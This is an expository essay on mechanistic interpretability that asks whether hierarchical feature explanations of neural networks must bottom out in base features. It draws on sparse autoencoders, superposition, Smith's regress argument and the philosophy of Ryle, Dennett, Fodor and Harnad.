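# Whether hierarchical feature explanations of neural networks must bottom out in base features

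## Features, sparse dictionaries and four kinds of hierarchy

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Most of these explanations rely on features. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate variable, that researchers take a network to represent, such as a passage being in Arabic or an image containing a curve. The explanations are often hierarchical. Researchers explain what a network does by the features it represents, and they explain those features by further features, as when an image classifier detects circles using units that detect curves. The question is whether this can go on indefinitely or must end in base features, which have no further explanation of the same kind.

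Whether hierarchical feature explanations must end in base features is unsettled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field, reports broad agreement that how to divide a network correctly into atomic units remains a central problem, and that "feature" still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Part of the difficulty is that when one feature is explained by a further feature, "further" can mean several things. Distinguishing these meanings requires some technical background.

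### Activations, directions and superposition

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights fixed by training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations. For any input, a layer's n activations can be treated as a vector in n-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers often study the residual stream. This is a vector for each word or word fragment, and successive layers add their results to it.

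The obvious place to look for features is in single neurons, each of which is one number in the list. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, some neurons in the early layers respond to curves and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models. Attention heads, the transformer components that move information between words, are often polysemantic too.

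Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. A direction is a vector in activation space, and an activation can extend far along it, a little, or not at all. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", which suggests that royalty and gender each have their own direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as a sum of features. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present to degree x₁, and feature 2 has direction W₂ and is present to degree x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus a similar term for each other feature present. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) shorten this to f(x) = Az(x), where x is now the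 input, z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present in it, and the columns of the matrix A are the directions. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, z(x) would have positive entries for tennis, each player, a decisive victory and a few other features, and zeros for nearly everything else.

The claim is that a feature lies along a direction once the network has computed it, but the computation itself can be nonlinear. For example, whether a text is about tennis is a complicated function of its words, and the network may need many layers to compute it. Elhage and colleagues give some reasons to expect the result to be represented linearly. The simplest algorithm for a neuron is to match its input against a template and fire in proportion to the match, which produces a linear representation. A neuron in the next layer can also detect a linearly represented feature in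 a single step, which it generally can't do if the feature is stored nonlinearly.

Defining a feature is harder, and Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions without committing to any. The first counts every function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it gives "cat plus car" the same standing as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, but a network that predicts protein structure may use some chemical regularity nobody has yet described. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They call this slightly circular. It also assumes that a set of such properties exists before any neurons are dedicated to them, which is close to the point at issue.

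An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the number of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products stay within ε of zero can grow exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.

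Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network, which they trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

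The pentagon shows both why superposition works and where it fails. Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of about 0.31, and spokes that are not neighbours have one of about −0.81. Suppose one feature is present with value 1. Measuring along all five spokes gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold a little above 0.31 picks out the right feature. Now suppose two features that are not neighbours are both present with value 1. Their vectors add up to 0.62 times the spoke between them. The network would produce the same activation if only the feature in between were present, with value 0.62, so no method can tell the two cases apart from that vector alone. Superposition is useful only if such coincidences are rare, so features must be sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are absent on any one input. *From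 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook of deep-learning theory, adds that important and frequently active features tend to get directions with less interference, while packing rare features together does less harm.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding features when a layer holds thousands of them in superposition. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Inspecting individual neurons will not reveal these features, and neither will older statistical methods that find at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of that work, they found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons.

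Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the parts. With simpler letters than theirs, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a function that makes every entry of f zero or positive and most of them zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. A latent is active on an input when its entry in f is above zero, and its column in D is its decoder direction. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

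L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some designs add a term to revive latents that never fire. No part of the loss measures whether a latent is meaningful. Researchers hope that a network's features are sparse, and that searching for sparse descriptions will therefore find them.

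For example, suppose activations consist of two numbers and an SAE has three latents, which the researcher has labelled blue, square and red. Their decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and c is zero. The encoder measures the activation along the same three directions, subtracts 0.5 from each reading and replaces any negative result with zero. A picture of a blue square produces the activation (4, 3), so the blue latent is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the square latent is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The red latent would be −4 − 0.5 = −4.5, so it is set to zero. The decoder returns 3.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0, 1) = (3.5, 2.5). Each coordinate is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If S is the sum of the latent values and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and the loss is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

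The reconstruction falls short on both coordinates. This is typical of SAEs with that penalty, because it pushes latent values to be small as well as limiting how many are nonzero. Later designs try to avoid this. The TopK variant, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values on each input.

In practice, researchers assign labels such as "blue" and "square" by collecting the inputs that most activate a latent and looking for what they have in common, or by asking a language model to do so. Such a label is a hypothesis about the latent. That the latent corresponds to something the original network represents is a further hypothesis, which is the reason to distinguish "latent" from "feature".

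### From linear representation to the strong feature hypothesis

The view that networks represent features as directions is the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues find two claims at its core: that a network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and that the length of a vector gives the intensity of the concept. Neither claim settles how much of a network the hypothesis covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates two readings. On the weak reading, some or many of the features a network uses are directions. On the strong reading, all of them are, or the vast majority. (Smith's word for a direction is "atom", a term from dictionary learning that carries no promise that the thing is indivisible.)

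The weak hypothesis has much more evidence behind it than the strong one. Researchers can often train a simple linear classifier to read a concept off a network's activations, and can often change a network's behaviour by adding a vector to them. SAEs also yield many latents that people find interpretable. These findings support the weak hypothesis, which Smith accepts. But they are poor evidence that all features are directions, since researchers used methods that look for directions. Sharkey and colleagues cite work which shows that the strong hypothesis is false for some models.

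A direction is monosemantic when it has one meaning that a person can state without reference to the rest of the network. The monosemanticity assumption is a separate assumption that every direction the network uses is monosemantic. Smith observes that it usually accompanies the linear representation hypothesis, although neither entails the other. In his example, a network might count how many times it has repeated some internal procedure and store the count along a direction, which is consistent with the strong linear hypothesis. Yet the count matches no property of the input or the output, so someone who looked only at the texts on which the direction was active would probably fail to interpret it. Conversely, every variable in a network might have a clear meaning while the network stored some of them in a format more complicated than a direction.

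If every variable that matters to the computation is a direction (the strong linear representation hypothesis) and every such direction has a meaning that can stand alone (the monosemanticity assumption), then a long enough list of directions with their meanings describes the entire computation. This conclusion, the strong feature hypothesis, is much stronger than either premise alone and needs both. Without monosemanticity, a complete list may have entries nobody can read, and even a fully readable list may omit part of the computation if the strong linear representation hypothesis is false.

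Smith is unsure how many researchers would defend the hypothesis when it is spelled out, but he does not think it is a straw man. Some research strategies seem to need it. One proposal, which Smith traces to Elhage and colleagues among others, is to make an AI system safe by checking every one of its features. This can guarantee safety only if the list of features is complete and each feature can be judged on its own. The hypothesis also raises the question about base features most directly, because if the network grasps each concept by having a feature for it, we can ask how it comes to have that feature.

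### Four ways for one feature to lie below another

Talk of levels suggests a single ladder. There are at least four, and each has its own relation between the rungs.

The taxonomic order runs from general to specific. One feature lies below another when every input that has the first also has the second, but not the reverse. Greyhound lies below dog, because every picture of a greyhound is a picture of a dog. Peng and colleagues use the same relation when they speak of a parent feature that is active whenever its child is. The order depends only on which inputs have which features, not on how the network stores or computes them. The most specific features are at the bottom, which may not be very interesting. Smith repeats an observation by Leo Gao of OpenAI that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could assign one latent to each example in its training data. Such a latent would have nothing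 below it only because a single example can't be divided further.

In the compositional order, a feature lies below those that are sums of it and others. For example, blue lies below blue square if the direction for blue square is the direction for blue plus the direction for square, each in some positive amount. The amounts must be positive because blue is also blue square minus square. If subtraction counted as composition, blue and blue square would each lie below the other, and there would be no order.

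Smith uses coloured shapes to show how an SAE can misrepresent composition. In the example, a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction, so there are six features and any coloured shape is a sum of two. But a large SAE may learn nine latents, one for each combination. For the earlier activation (4, 3), an SAE with a single blue-square latent in the direction (0.8, 0.6) computes 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5 and subtracts 0.5, which leaves 4.5. The decoder returns (3.6, 2.7). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.45, so the loss is 0.70, compared with 1.1 for separate blue and square latents. The compound latent gives a lower loss on this input even though the network has no blue-square feature. It takes up an entry in the dictionary and is of little use for blue circles, but a large dictionary has room for it.

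The blue-square latent is also perfectly monosemantic, in that anyone can say what it means. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce, Leask and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a red triangle, which is one clear concept but still decomposes into red and triangle. A feature can therefore have a single meaning without being atomic, since an atomic feature is one that does not decompose into other features under some stated test.

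In the computational order, a feature lies below the features that the network computes from it. In InceptionV1, for example, circle detectors receive input from curve detectors and a more primitive circle detector in the previous layer. A set of features and the weights that connect them is called a circuit. The study of circuits goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which looked for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons. Computation differs from composition, though the two are easy to confuse because in both the higher feature can be said to "consist of" the lower ones. Composition adds directions within one activation space, whereas computation goes from one layer's space to another's, normally through a nonlinear function. The circle direction in the later layer is not a sum of the curve directions in the earlier one, because they are vectors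 in different spaces.

The remaining hierarchy is the order of content, in which a feature lies below those whose meaning it helps to explain. Smith asks how much it explains to say that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature. This answer tells us something about the format in which the network holds the information, but it defers the explanation. One network might have a direction that responds only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, while another has a direction that also responds to Arabic grammar. A researcher who looked at the examples that most activate each direction could well label both "Arabic text". The two directions get their meaning from different things, and those things lie below them in the order of content.

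A feature's meaning may also depend on what happens after it is computed. Smith holds, after Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. While studying how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Judged by the examples in the whole dataset that activated them most, many of the same latents seemed to have a narrower role. If he is right that their role in the circuit is what counts there, then part of what explains a feature's meaning lies in later layers, rather than in the earlier layers it is computed from. The loop counter is a simpler example, because it is computed from the previous count but means a number of repetitions because another part of the procedure uses it to decide when to stop.

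### Where the orders disagree

The taxonomic and compositional orders can rank the same features in opposite ways. Blue square is below blue in the taxonomic order because every blue square is blue, but above it in the compositional order because blue is one of its components. The same reversal occurs whenever a specific feature is a sum of more general ones, since each added component narrows the range of inputs that have the feature. Greyhound, for example, can be at the bottom of a taxonomy and also at the top of a composition if the network represents it as dog plus a number of traits of build and coat.

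The computational order need not agree with either. Smith describes a network that first recognises a dog and then refines this into breeds, but immediately wonders whether it is the other way round. A network could detect a dog and then use the length of its snout to determine the breed, or it could have detectors for greyhounds, poodles and so on and compute "dog" as the presence of any of them. The same inputs would activate the same features in both networks, so the taxonomy would be the same, but the first would compute "dog" before "greyhound" and the second would compute it after.

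This ambiguity affects how to read experiments. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an ordinary one. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that they labelled science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, energy and words beginning with E. They cautioned that "meta-features may not be intrinsically lower level than SAE features", since Einstein is arguably more fine-grained than man and may be the better abstraction for some purposes. The parts are below Einstein in composition, but most of them are above it in the taxonomy.

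The decomposition also does not establish an order of computation. Bussmann and colleagues argue that Germany and physics are always present when Einstein is, so the sparsest dictionary has an Einstein latent that also boosts the directions for Germany and physics. That is compatible with a network that identifies the name first and derives the nationality from it. An experiment on decoder directions cannot determine the order, because it examines a single layer's dictionary and none of the weights the network used to compute what the dictionary describes.

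"Base feature" therefore has no definite meaning until one specifies which order it refers to. If one person says that dog is more basic than greyhound and another says the reverse, they may be using different orders. The first may be right that dog is more general without having shown anything about how the network works.

A lowest member of an order is one with nothing below it. There may be many lowest members, and none of them has to lie below everything else. An order could lack one because the chain of lower items never ends, or because the chain leads back to where it started, in which case the relation was not strictly an order. If there is a lowest member, it could be a feature, but it could also be something of another kind, such as the brightness of a pixel, a weight, or a piece of circuitry that doesn't represent anything. For each of the four orders (the taxonomic order, the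 compositional order, the computational order and the order of content), we therefore need to ask whether there must be a lowest member and whether that member must be a feature.

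## The regress argument against explaining concepts by concept features

In the order of content, a feature lies below the features whose meaning it helps to explain. In a passage about chess in his 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis, Smith gave a general argument that features can't do all the explaining in this order. Suppose a player chooses a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The picture may well exist, but the player must still find a legal move in it, which is hardly easier than finding one on the board. If we explain that step by another representation, and the next step by yet another, the explanation never ends.

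In a later review of the essay, Smith gave the point more weight. He thought he should have been bold enough to call the hypothesis wrong in the title, and that infinite recursion was probably "always fatal" to versions of it that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asked, how does the feature understand the concept? He compared this to the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining how a person sees or thinks by putting a smaller person inside the head to do it.

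### The premises

Smith also conceded that the essay rambled in places and that numbered points might have served it better. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model understands a concept by activating a feature for that concept.
2. Something must explain why the activation means this concept and not another.
3. The explanation always cites further features that have meanings of their own.
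4. A forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, has finitely many parts and no loops.

If a network has a feature for Arabic text, something must explain why that feature's activation means Arabic. By premise 3, the explanation cites another meaningful feature, which needs its own explanation, and so on without end. Suppose that each explaining feature comes from an earlier point in the network than the feature it explains. A transformer with 12 layers then has room for at most 13 features in the chain, one in the vectors that enter the first layer and one after each layer. The thirteenth would need an explanation from a point before the network begins, so the four premises can't all be true.

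The contradiction depends on the explanations running backwards through the layers. A single layer has infinitely many directions, so a chain of explanations that stayed within it could go on forever. If the network uses only a finite list of features, an endless chain must eventually return to an earlier feature, which would then help to explain its own meaning. Ruling this out requires a further premise that explanations of meaning are never circular. That premise is not obvious if a feature's meaning depends partly on its use. The loop counter gets its meaning from the later step that reads it, and that step may count as a stopping test only because it reads the counter. Premise 4 doesn't exclude this kind of circular explanation, because it applies only to loops in the computation.

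Premise 4 is fairly secure as a claim about computation. A language model generates its answer one word fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, which is a kind of loop. But each fragment adds only one more pass through the network, so a 500-fragment answer from a 12-layer network takes at most 6,000 layers of computation in sequence, and that sequence still has a first layer.

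Premise 3 is the easiest to give up. Denying it means that we can explain the meaning of at least one feature without citing other meaningful features. The chain then ends, and its last member is a base feature in the thin sense that explanation by features stops there. It doesn't follow that there is a stock of base features from which all the others get their meaning. The last feature might not be simple or atomic, the chains for other concepts might end in different features, and the last feature might get its meaning from the connections around it. One could also give up premise 1. Some concepts would then have no feature, so an explanation of how the model handles them need not start or end with one.

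Monosemanticity doesn't require premise 3, because it concerns whether a person can state a direction's meaning, not how the direction came to have it. The premise may seem plausible because, if a network's whole computation consists of meaningful features, there seems to be nothing else to cite, but a curve detector could have a perfectly clear meaning entirely because of how its weights respond to pixels. Smith's "always fatal" is therefore too strong if the strong feature hypothesis is only about which variables a network contains. It is much more plausible if the hypothesis is also about what the network's understanding consists in, since a list of features and their meanings leaves out whatever gives them those meanings.

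### Ryle's regress

Smith's argument descends from one that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made against a common picture of human intelligence. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Ryle described this picture as the doctrine that practical activities are intelligent only because internal acts of considering propositions accompany them. He developed his attack in a chapter of the same name in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he called the doctrine the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook by it, and a chess player must run through the relevant rules and maxims before making a good move.

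Ryle's main objection was that people can consider a rule intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act to guide it, nobody could begin. He found this problem in both choosing a rule and applying it. A chess player knows thousands of maxims, and something must bring the relevant one to mind. If the player finds it by reflecting on which maxim to consider, that reflection needs guidance too. Once the player has a maxim, applying it also takes skill, because a general maxim can't cover every detail of the position. Ryle gave the example of a soldier, who doesn't become a shrewd general merely by endorsing Clausewitz's principles.

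Both problems have counterparts in a network. Suppose a chess network has a direction for the rule that a knight moves two squares along a row or column and one square to the side. Something must activate this direction when a knight's move is in question, and something must use the active direction to work out which squares a particular knight can move to. Smith's question about how the feature understands the concept mostly concerns the earlier layers, which activate the feature, while Ryle's point about application concerns the later layers that use it. A rule has no effect until a mechanism acts on it, and a mechanism that only looked up further rules would never produce a move.

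In Ryle's regress, the act of considering a rule has to be intelligent if it is to make the later act intelligent. A feature, by contrast, doesn't have to understand anything. If anything understands Arabic, it is the model, and the activation of a direction is one event in the process. A researcher still has to explain why "Arabic" is the right label for the direction and not, say, "text written from right to left", which would include Hebrew. But they can do this by describing what activates the direction and what the network does as a result, and nothing in that description has to understand Arabic. The regress is therefore a problem for someone who locates the model's understanding in the feature, but not for everyone who thinks that networks have features.

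Ryle himself concluded that "what distinguishes sensible from silly operations is not their parentage but their procedure". He held that a skill is a disposition to act well in a range of circumstances, not a hidden event that comes before the action. He noted that people avoided fallacies before Aristotle formulated any rules of reasoning, and that a witty person usually can't give a recipe for jokes.

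### Knowledge without a representation

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher strongly influenced by Ryle, used this conclusion to explain how a system can have knowledge that isn't written down anywhere in it. Smith draws mainly on Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), which argues against the slogan "no computation without representation", the assumption that a system which models something must contain an internal item that stands for it.

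Dennett distinguished three ways of representing something. A system represents something explicitly if some working part contains symbols or a structure that codes for it, as a spreadsheet cell codes for a price. A system represents something implicitly if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. For example, a database containing "Fido is a greyhound" and "greyhounds are dogs" implicitly represents that Fido is a dog. A system represents something tacitly if it has that knowledge through how it behaves, with no internal state that stands for it. One of Dennett's examples is a lift with one program for working days and another for nights and weekends. While the first program runs, the lift behaves as it should on a working day, but it need not contain any statement about what day it is.

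Dennett credited Ryle with the point that the tacit kind comes first. Something has to infer "Fido is a dog" from the contents of the database. Adding a rule of inference to the database doesn't help, because something then has to apply that rule. At some stage the system must simply be built to draw the inference.

Tacit knowledge need not be trivial. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (1995), Dennett described a workshop at which the roboticist Maja Mataric showed a video of her robots moving through a laboratory as a group. "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing," she said. Dennett thought this, like all the research at the workshop, showed systems achieving surprisingly sophisticated behaviour without explicitly representing what they were doing. Smith gives the biological example that many animals promote their reproductive success fairly well through many separate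 behaviours, although no state inside them represents that goal.

Smith's knight example shows how tacit knowledge stops the regress. A network might look up and apply an explicit rule for how knights move, or it might have circuits that produce the right moves without such a rule. Suppose a network has one feature for each possible position of a knight and one for each possible move. Connections run from "knight on b1" to the moves to a3, c3 and d2, the only squares a knight can reach from b1 on an empty board. With similar connections from the other 63 squares, there are 336 in total. This network gets every knight's move right, but none of its activations represents the rule. The rule is a pattern that someone could notice by inspecting all 336 connections.

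In this network the positions and moves are explicit, and only the rule is tacit. Smith doesn't deny that networks contain explicit representations, and he would be rather surprised to find a chess player with no explicit representation of the board. But he argues that the step from position to move needs no further feature. Premise 3 is false for this network, because explaining how it handles knights soon leads to connections, which are not features.

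Premise 1 is also doubtful here, because the network can use the concept of a knight's move without having a feature for it. This affects how many features researchers should expect to find. Smith reports that an Anthropic team that had trained an SAE with 34 million latents speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features. He thinks one reason for such estimates is that models can recite facts for which nobody has found a feature. But reciting a fact implies an undiscovered feature only if a model can't know something without having a feature for it.

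### AlphaZero and the Arabic feature

Smith's larger example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. AlphaZero combines a neural network that rates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose that the network alone gives the position after move B a rating of 0.55 and the position after move A a rating of 0.50. The program then searches hundreds of continuations, and their average rating is 0.60 after A and 0.40 after B. It plays A, which is in fact the stronger move. (These figures are invented, and the real procedure is more complicated.)

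In one sense AlphaZero represents the fact that A is stronger, because it stores the two averages in memory and compares them. Smith allows that the decision itself must be explicit somewhere. The reason for the decision may be missing, though. For example, A might prevent an attack on the queen twenty moves later. The search would have rated many positions with the attack and many without it, but nothing in the program has to represent "A prevents the attack". In some other cases the network may detect the relevant advantage directly, and a researcher could then read it from the activations.

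This shows that a system can choose well for reasons it doesn't represent. It doesn't show that neural networks work this way, since AlphaZero's search is an ordinary program that calls the network repeatedly. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and he offers the case only as a clear proof that tacit computation exists. In the discussion below the essay, he added that implementations, not tasks, are explicit or tacit. For example, a program could rank chess moves by computing an explicit rule, by searching, or with a neural network. The first method is explicit, the second is perhaps tacit, and the third could be either. Smith objects that strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis assume the third must secretly be explicit.

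Persian text would help distinguish Smith's two directions for the Arabic feature in a language model, one that responds only to Arabic letters and one that also responds to grammar. Persian uses a version of the Arabic script but has a different grammar, so the first direction should respond to a Persian newspaper almost as strongly as to an Arabic one, while the second should respond less strongly.

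Although "it has an Arabic feature" describes both networks equally well, the explanations of the two directions would also differ in length. For the letter detector, a researcher would list the letters that raise its activation and give their weights. Each letter has its own vector only because a fixed table assigns it one, so the explanation reaches the input almost immediately. For the grammar detector, the researcher might cite features for the definite article, verb endings, and agreement between nouns and adjectives, and would then have to explain each one. Some of these steps might be like the knight's move, with a great many connections that together respond to Arabic grammar but no feature for any of its rules.

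### Ever simpler subsystems

In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended explanation by inner representations against Ryle's argument, using a deliberately silly story. A little man lives in your head and keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, he takes down the book of instructions and reads them one at a time. For each instruction, he works a control that moves wheels, cogs and levers so that, for example, your hand takes hold of the lace. When he reads the word "end", he puts the book back.

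As it stands, this is the homunculus fallacy. But Fodor went on to give the little man subordinates. The instruction to take the left end of the lace goes to a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers search the inputs for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand. Each has a smaller job than the man above. Fodor called the little man a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for abilities that psychologists couldn't yet explain. He insisted that the little man was not an explanation, and that assigning him a job made the gap in their knowledge plain.

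Dennett made the shrinking of the jobs into a general method. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he describes a programmer who divides a task such as understanding English questions among subsystems that evaluate, remember and discriminate, then divides each of these into less clever ones. Eventually the subsystems only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them. Dennett quotes this passage in *Competition in the brain* (2008) and still largely accepts it. William Lycan, another philosopher who defended this approach, held in *Consciousness* (1987) that there is no single level at which parts with purposes give way to mere mechanism. The same part can be a function relative to the level below it and a structure relative to the level above.

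A neural network can pick the larger of two numbers with a single unit. The unit subtracts b from a and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network then adds b:

larger(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

If a is 7 and b is 4, the unit gives 3 and the output is 3 + 4 = 7. If a is 2 and b is 9, the subtraction gives −7, the unit replaces it with 0, and the output is 9. You could call the unit's activation a feature, namely the amount by which a exceeds b. But picking the larger number also depends on the weights of 1 and −1, the replacement of negative values and the final addition, none of which requires an understanding of what "larger" means.

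Under the method, an explanation by further representations makes progress when it leaves a simpler task. The mental chessboard fails this test if choosing a move on it is as hard as choosing one on the real board. Letter features pass, because recognising one letter is much easier than recognising Arabic. Premise 3 has no such requirement, so it allows a chain in which each feature draws its meaning from another that is just as hard to explain, and such a chain makes no progress however long it is. If every step must leave a simpler task, a researcher studying a finite network will reach a single weight or operation after a limited number of steps. On this reply, the chain must end, but explanations by features are not worthless just because they come before the end.

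Nizami rejects this reply in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, objecting that Dennett and the psychologist Fred Attneave, who also proposed ever stupider homunculi, merely assume that states which are about something can reduce to states which aren't. The objection is weak for a competence such as picking the larger number, because the mechanism leaves nothing about the performance to explain. It is stronger for meaning, because someone could accept the full mechanism of the Arabic detector and still ask why its activation is about Arabic. A researcher can check whether "Arabic" is the right label without settling this dispute, but a claim that the model understands Arabic depends on it.

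Ryle's followers object instead that Fodor mistook a question about concepts for a question about mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor admitted in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that he would be "in trouble" if this were right, and he spent much effort on replies that Julia Tanney later judged unsuccessful. Fodor also used the regress himself. In the 1968 paper, he argued that a person can't have one set of instructions for speaking Latin and another for speaking Latin well, since there would then have to be a third for speaking it well in a good way, and so on.

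Even among those who accept the method, it is unclear where it stops. By 2008 Dennett thought that he had ended the series "at least one step too early". He had treated neurons as simple machines, like the adders in a computer, but had come to see them as competitors for energy and influence, with something like interests of their own. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that, on this revised view, the hierarchy one gets by dividing a person's abilities into smaller abilities may not match the one that one gets by building up from neurons. Similarly, a researcher might divide an artificial network's ability to recognise Arabic into sensible subtasks and find that no part of the network performs any of them.

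### Features as a format

A defender of features can avoid the regress by claiming only that directions are the format in which a network stores its variables, leaving open whether people can interpret them. This keeps the strong linear representation hypothesis but drops the monosemanticity assumption. The theory then no longer includes premise 1, because saying that a network stores something along a direction doesn't explain how the network understands it. Likewise, learning that a computer stores numbers in binary is useful but doesn't explain how it calculates a tax bill.

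Smith remains sceptical of this position but thinks it is more defensible and more interesting than the version with monosemanticity. In the discussion below the essay, he said that a mechanism would count against it if it clearly played a part in the network's algorithm but was hard to express as operations on directions. The position is therefore testable, unlike vaguer claims about features. Sharkey and colleagues cite work finding that the strong linear representation hypothesis is false for some models, which may already count against the position.

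Retreating to a claim about format also has a drawback, since even a complete list of directions is no use for checking a model's safety if nobody knows what the directions mean.

An intermediate position is that every direction has a clear meaning and that circuits give it that meaning. Smith suggests something close to this when he says that circuits may come first and that features may sometimes be a residue of tacit computation. The regress doesn't arise here, because researchers can explain each feature in terms of weights and operations. But the list of features is then no longer the whole explanation, and researchers have to study the circuits to know whether the labels are right. In his review, Smith maintained that researchers should understand representations through what they do in the network, because he thinks their function gives them their meaning.

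### Whether "tacit" explains anything

Smith's appeal to tacit knowledge does not by itself explain a network's behavior. Saying "the network knows it tacitly" defers the explanation, just as saying "the network has a feature for it" does. Calling knowledge tacit means that no internal state stands for it, which leaves open how the system produces its behavior. In the chess example, the 336 connections explain the moves, and calling the knowledge tacit only means that there was no rule among the activations.

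Dennett thinks that knowing about a disposition can sometimes be enough. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, he compares Ryle's dispositions to bank balances. A financial genius can know everything worth knowing about balances without knowing the machinery banks use to maintain them. But Dennett adds that the mind is not so straightforward. The comparison is even less helpful for interpretability, because researchers who study a network's internals are asking about the machinery.

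The boundary between tacit and explicit is also less sharp than the examples make it seem. Suppose a second chess network applies the same eight weights at every square, one for each way a knight can jump. (Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, reuse weights like this.) If a researcher deletes the weight for "two up and one to the right", no knight can make that jump from any square. In the first network, deleting the connection from b1 to c3 would affect only that one move. Neither network has an activation that stands for the rule, but the eight weights have the same structure as the rule, and such a structure can count as an explicit representation on the definition that Smith takes from Dennett. The regress argument requires only the narrower conclusion that the rule is not applied by another meaningful activation, which is true of both networks.

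AlphaZero is a harder case because a complete description of its mechanism exists but may not be the explanation anyone wanted. A log of the search would list every position the program examined and every rating it gave. This would fully account for the choice of A but would do little to help a chess player understand why A was better. Smith uses the example to illustrate a kind of irreducibility, in which the reasons exist only at the level of the whole system. But a short, accurate reason may exist even if the program doesn't explicitly contain it. If A works because it prevents an attack on the queen, a person who studied the log could discover this and use it to predict what the program would do in similar positions. Whether such summaries exist for most of what a network does is an empirical question, and the regress argument gives no reason to expect either answer.

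## Whether explanation needs a lowest level

If explaining concepts by further concept features leads to a regress, the explanation must end in something other than concept features, be circular or continue forever. Philosophers have faced the same options in explaining words, concepts, biological mechanisms and matter. They disagree, partly because they wanted a lowest level for different purposes.

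### Definitions that end in detectors

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols that the learner can't read. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, much as codebreakers do, but Harnad thinks someone with no first language never could. Since the dictionary is finite, the learner eventually comes back to words already looked up, so the problem is circularity rather than an endless supply of new words.

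Harnad's solution is to connect some words to things that aren't symbols. When someone sees a horse, the mind forms an analogue copy of the pattern the senses receive, which Harnad calls an iconic representation. The mind can judge how alike two horses look by overlaying their copies. But the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys, so classifying them takes a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever one might confuse with them. The word "horse" names what this detector picks out. If "stripes" has a detector too, "zebra" can be defined as "horse" and "stripes", and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad suggested that a neural network might learn the detectors.

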